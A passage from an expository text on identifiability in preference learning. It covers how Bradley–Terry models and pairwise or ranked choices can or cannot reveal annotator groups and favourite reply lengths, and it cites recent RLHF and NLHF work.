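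"Almost always" allows exceptions, so *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) distinguishes this generic guarantee from a strict one that covers every case. The people who disagree about worked examples are one exception if their scores are equally spaced. When two equally large groups have exactly opposite scores, choices between any two options split evenly however large or small the scores are, and adding more options doesn't help. Groups with nearly opposite scores are identifiable in principle, but the pairwise probabilities are so close to one half that a developer would need a huge number of answers.

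*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of training methods, reports that pairwise choices can't identify types of annotators and that rankings of at least three replies are necessary. That is true without further assumptions, but not for two Bradley-Terry types with known choice probabilities. Rankings do make the types much easier to identify. One ranking of 0, 5 and 10 examples from each person would reveal the two opposed groups.

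Without a model of the types, even the share of people who like each option best can remain unknown. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) want a system to produce each reply about as often as people rank it first. They point out that different populations can produce the same pairwise data. For example, every pair also splits evenly if half of the people rank 5 examples first, then 0, then 10, and the other half rank 10 first, then 0, then 5. Nobody in that population likes 0 examples best, but half of the original population does. Kim and colleagues therefore calculate the range of shares compatible with the data and use it to choose a policy.

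The second population contains people who put the middle option last. If everyone is single-peaked on a known axis and answers without errors, pairwise choices determine the share of people who like each length best. A person prefers 200 words to 800, the next length on the list, exactly when their best length is 200 or less. So the share of people who choose the shorter of two neighbouring lengths equals the share whose best length is that one or shorter. In the five-person example, nobody chooses 50 words over 200 and 40% choose 200 over 800, so 40% like 200 best and 60% like 800 best.

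The same comparisons also identify the median person's favourite length, which is the first length that a majority prefers to the next one up. Random errors at a constant rate below one half would distort the shares but not change this median, because they move every percentage towards 50% without crossing it. A developer could therefore find the median from anonymous choices between neighbouring lengths, without a Bradley-Terry fit. If some people have two peaks, though, the length found this way may lose a majority vote to another length. If everyone is single-peaked, the share choosing the shorter length can't fall from one pair of neighbours to the next longer pair, so a fall is a warning sign, but it doesn't always appear when someone has two peaks. Among Ana, Bob and Carla, two of the three choose 50 words over 200 and two choose 200 over 800, as if two single-peaked people liked 50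 words best and one liked 800 best.
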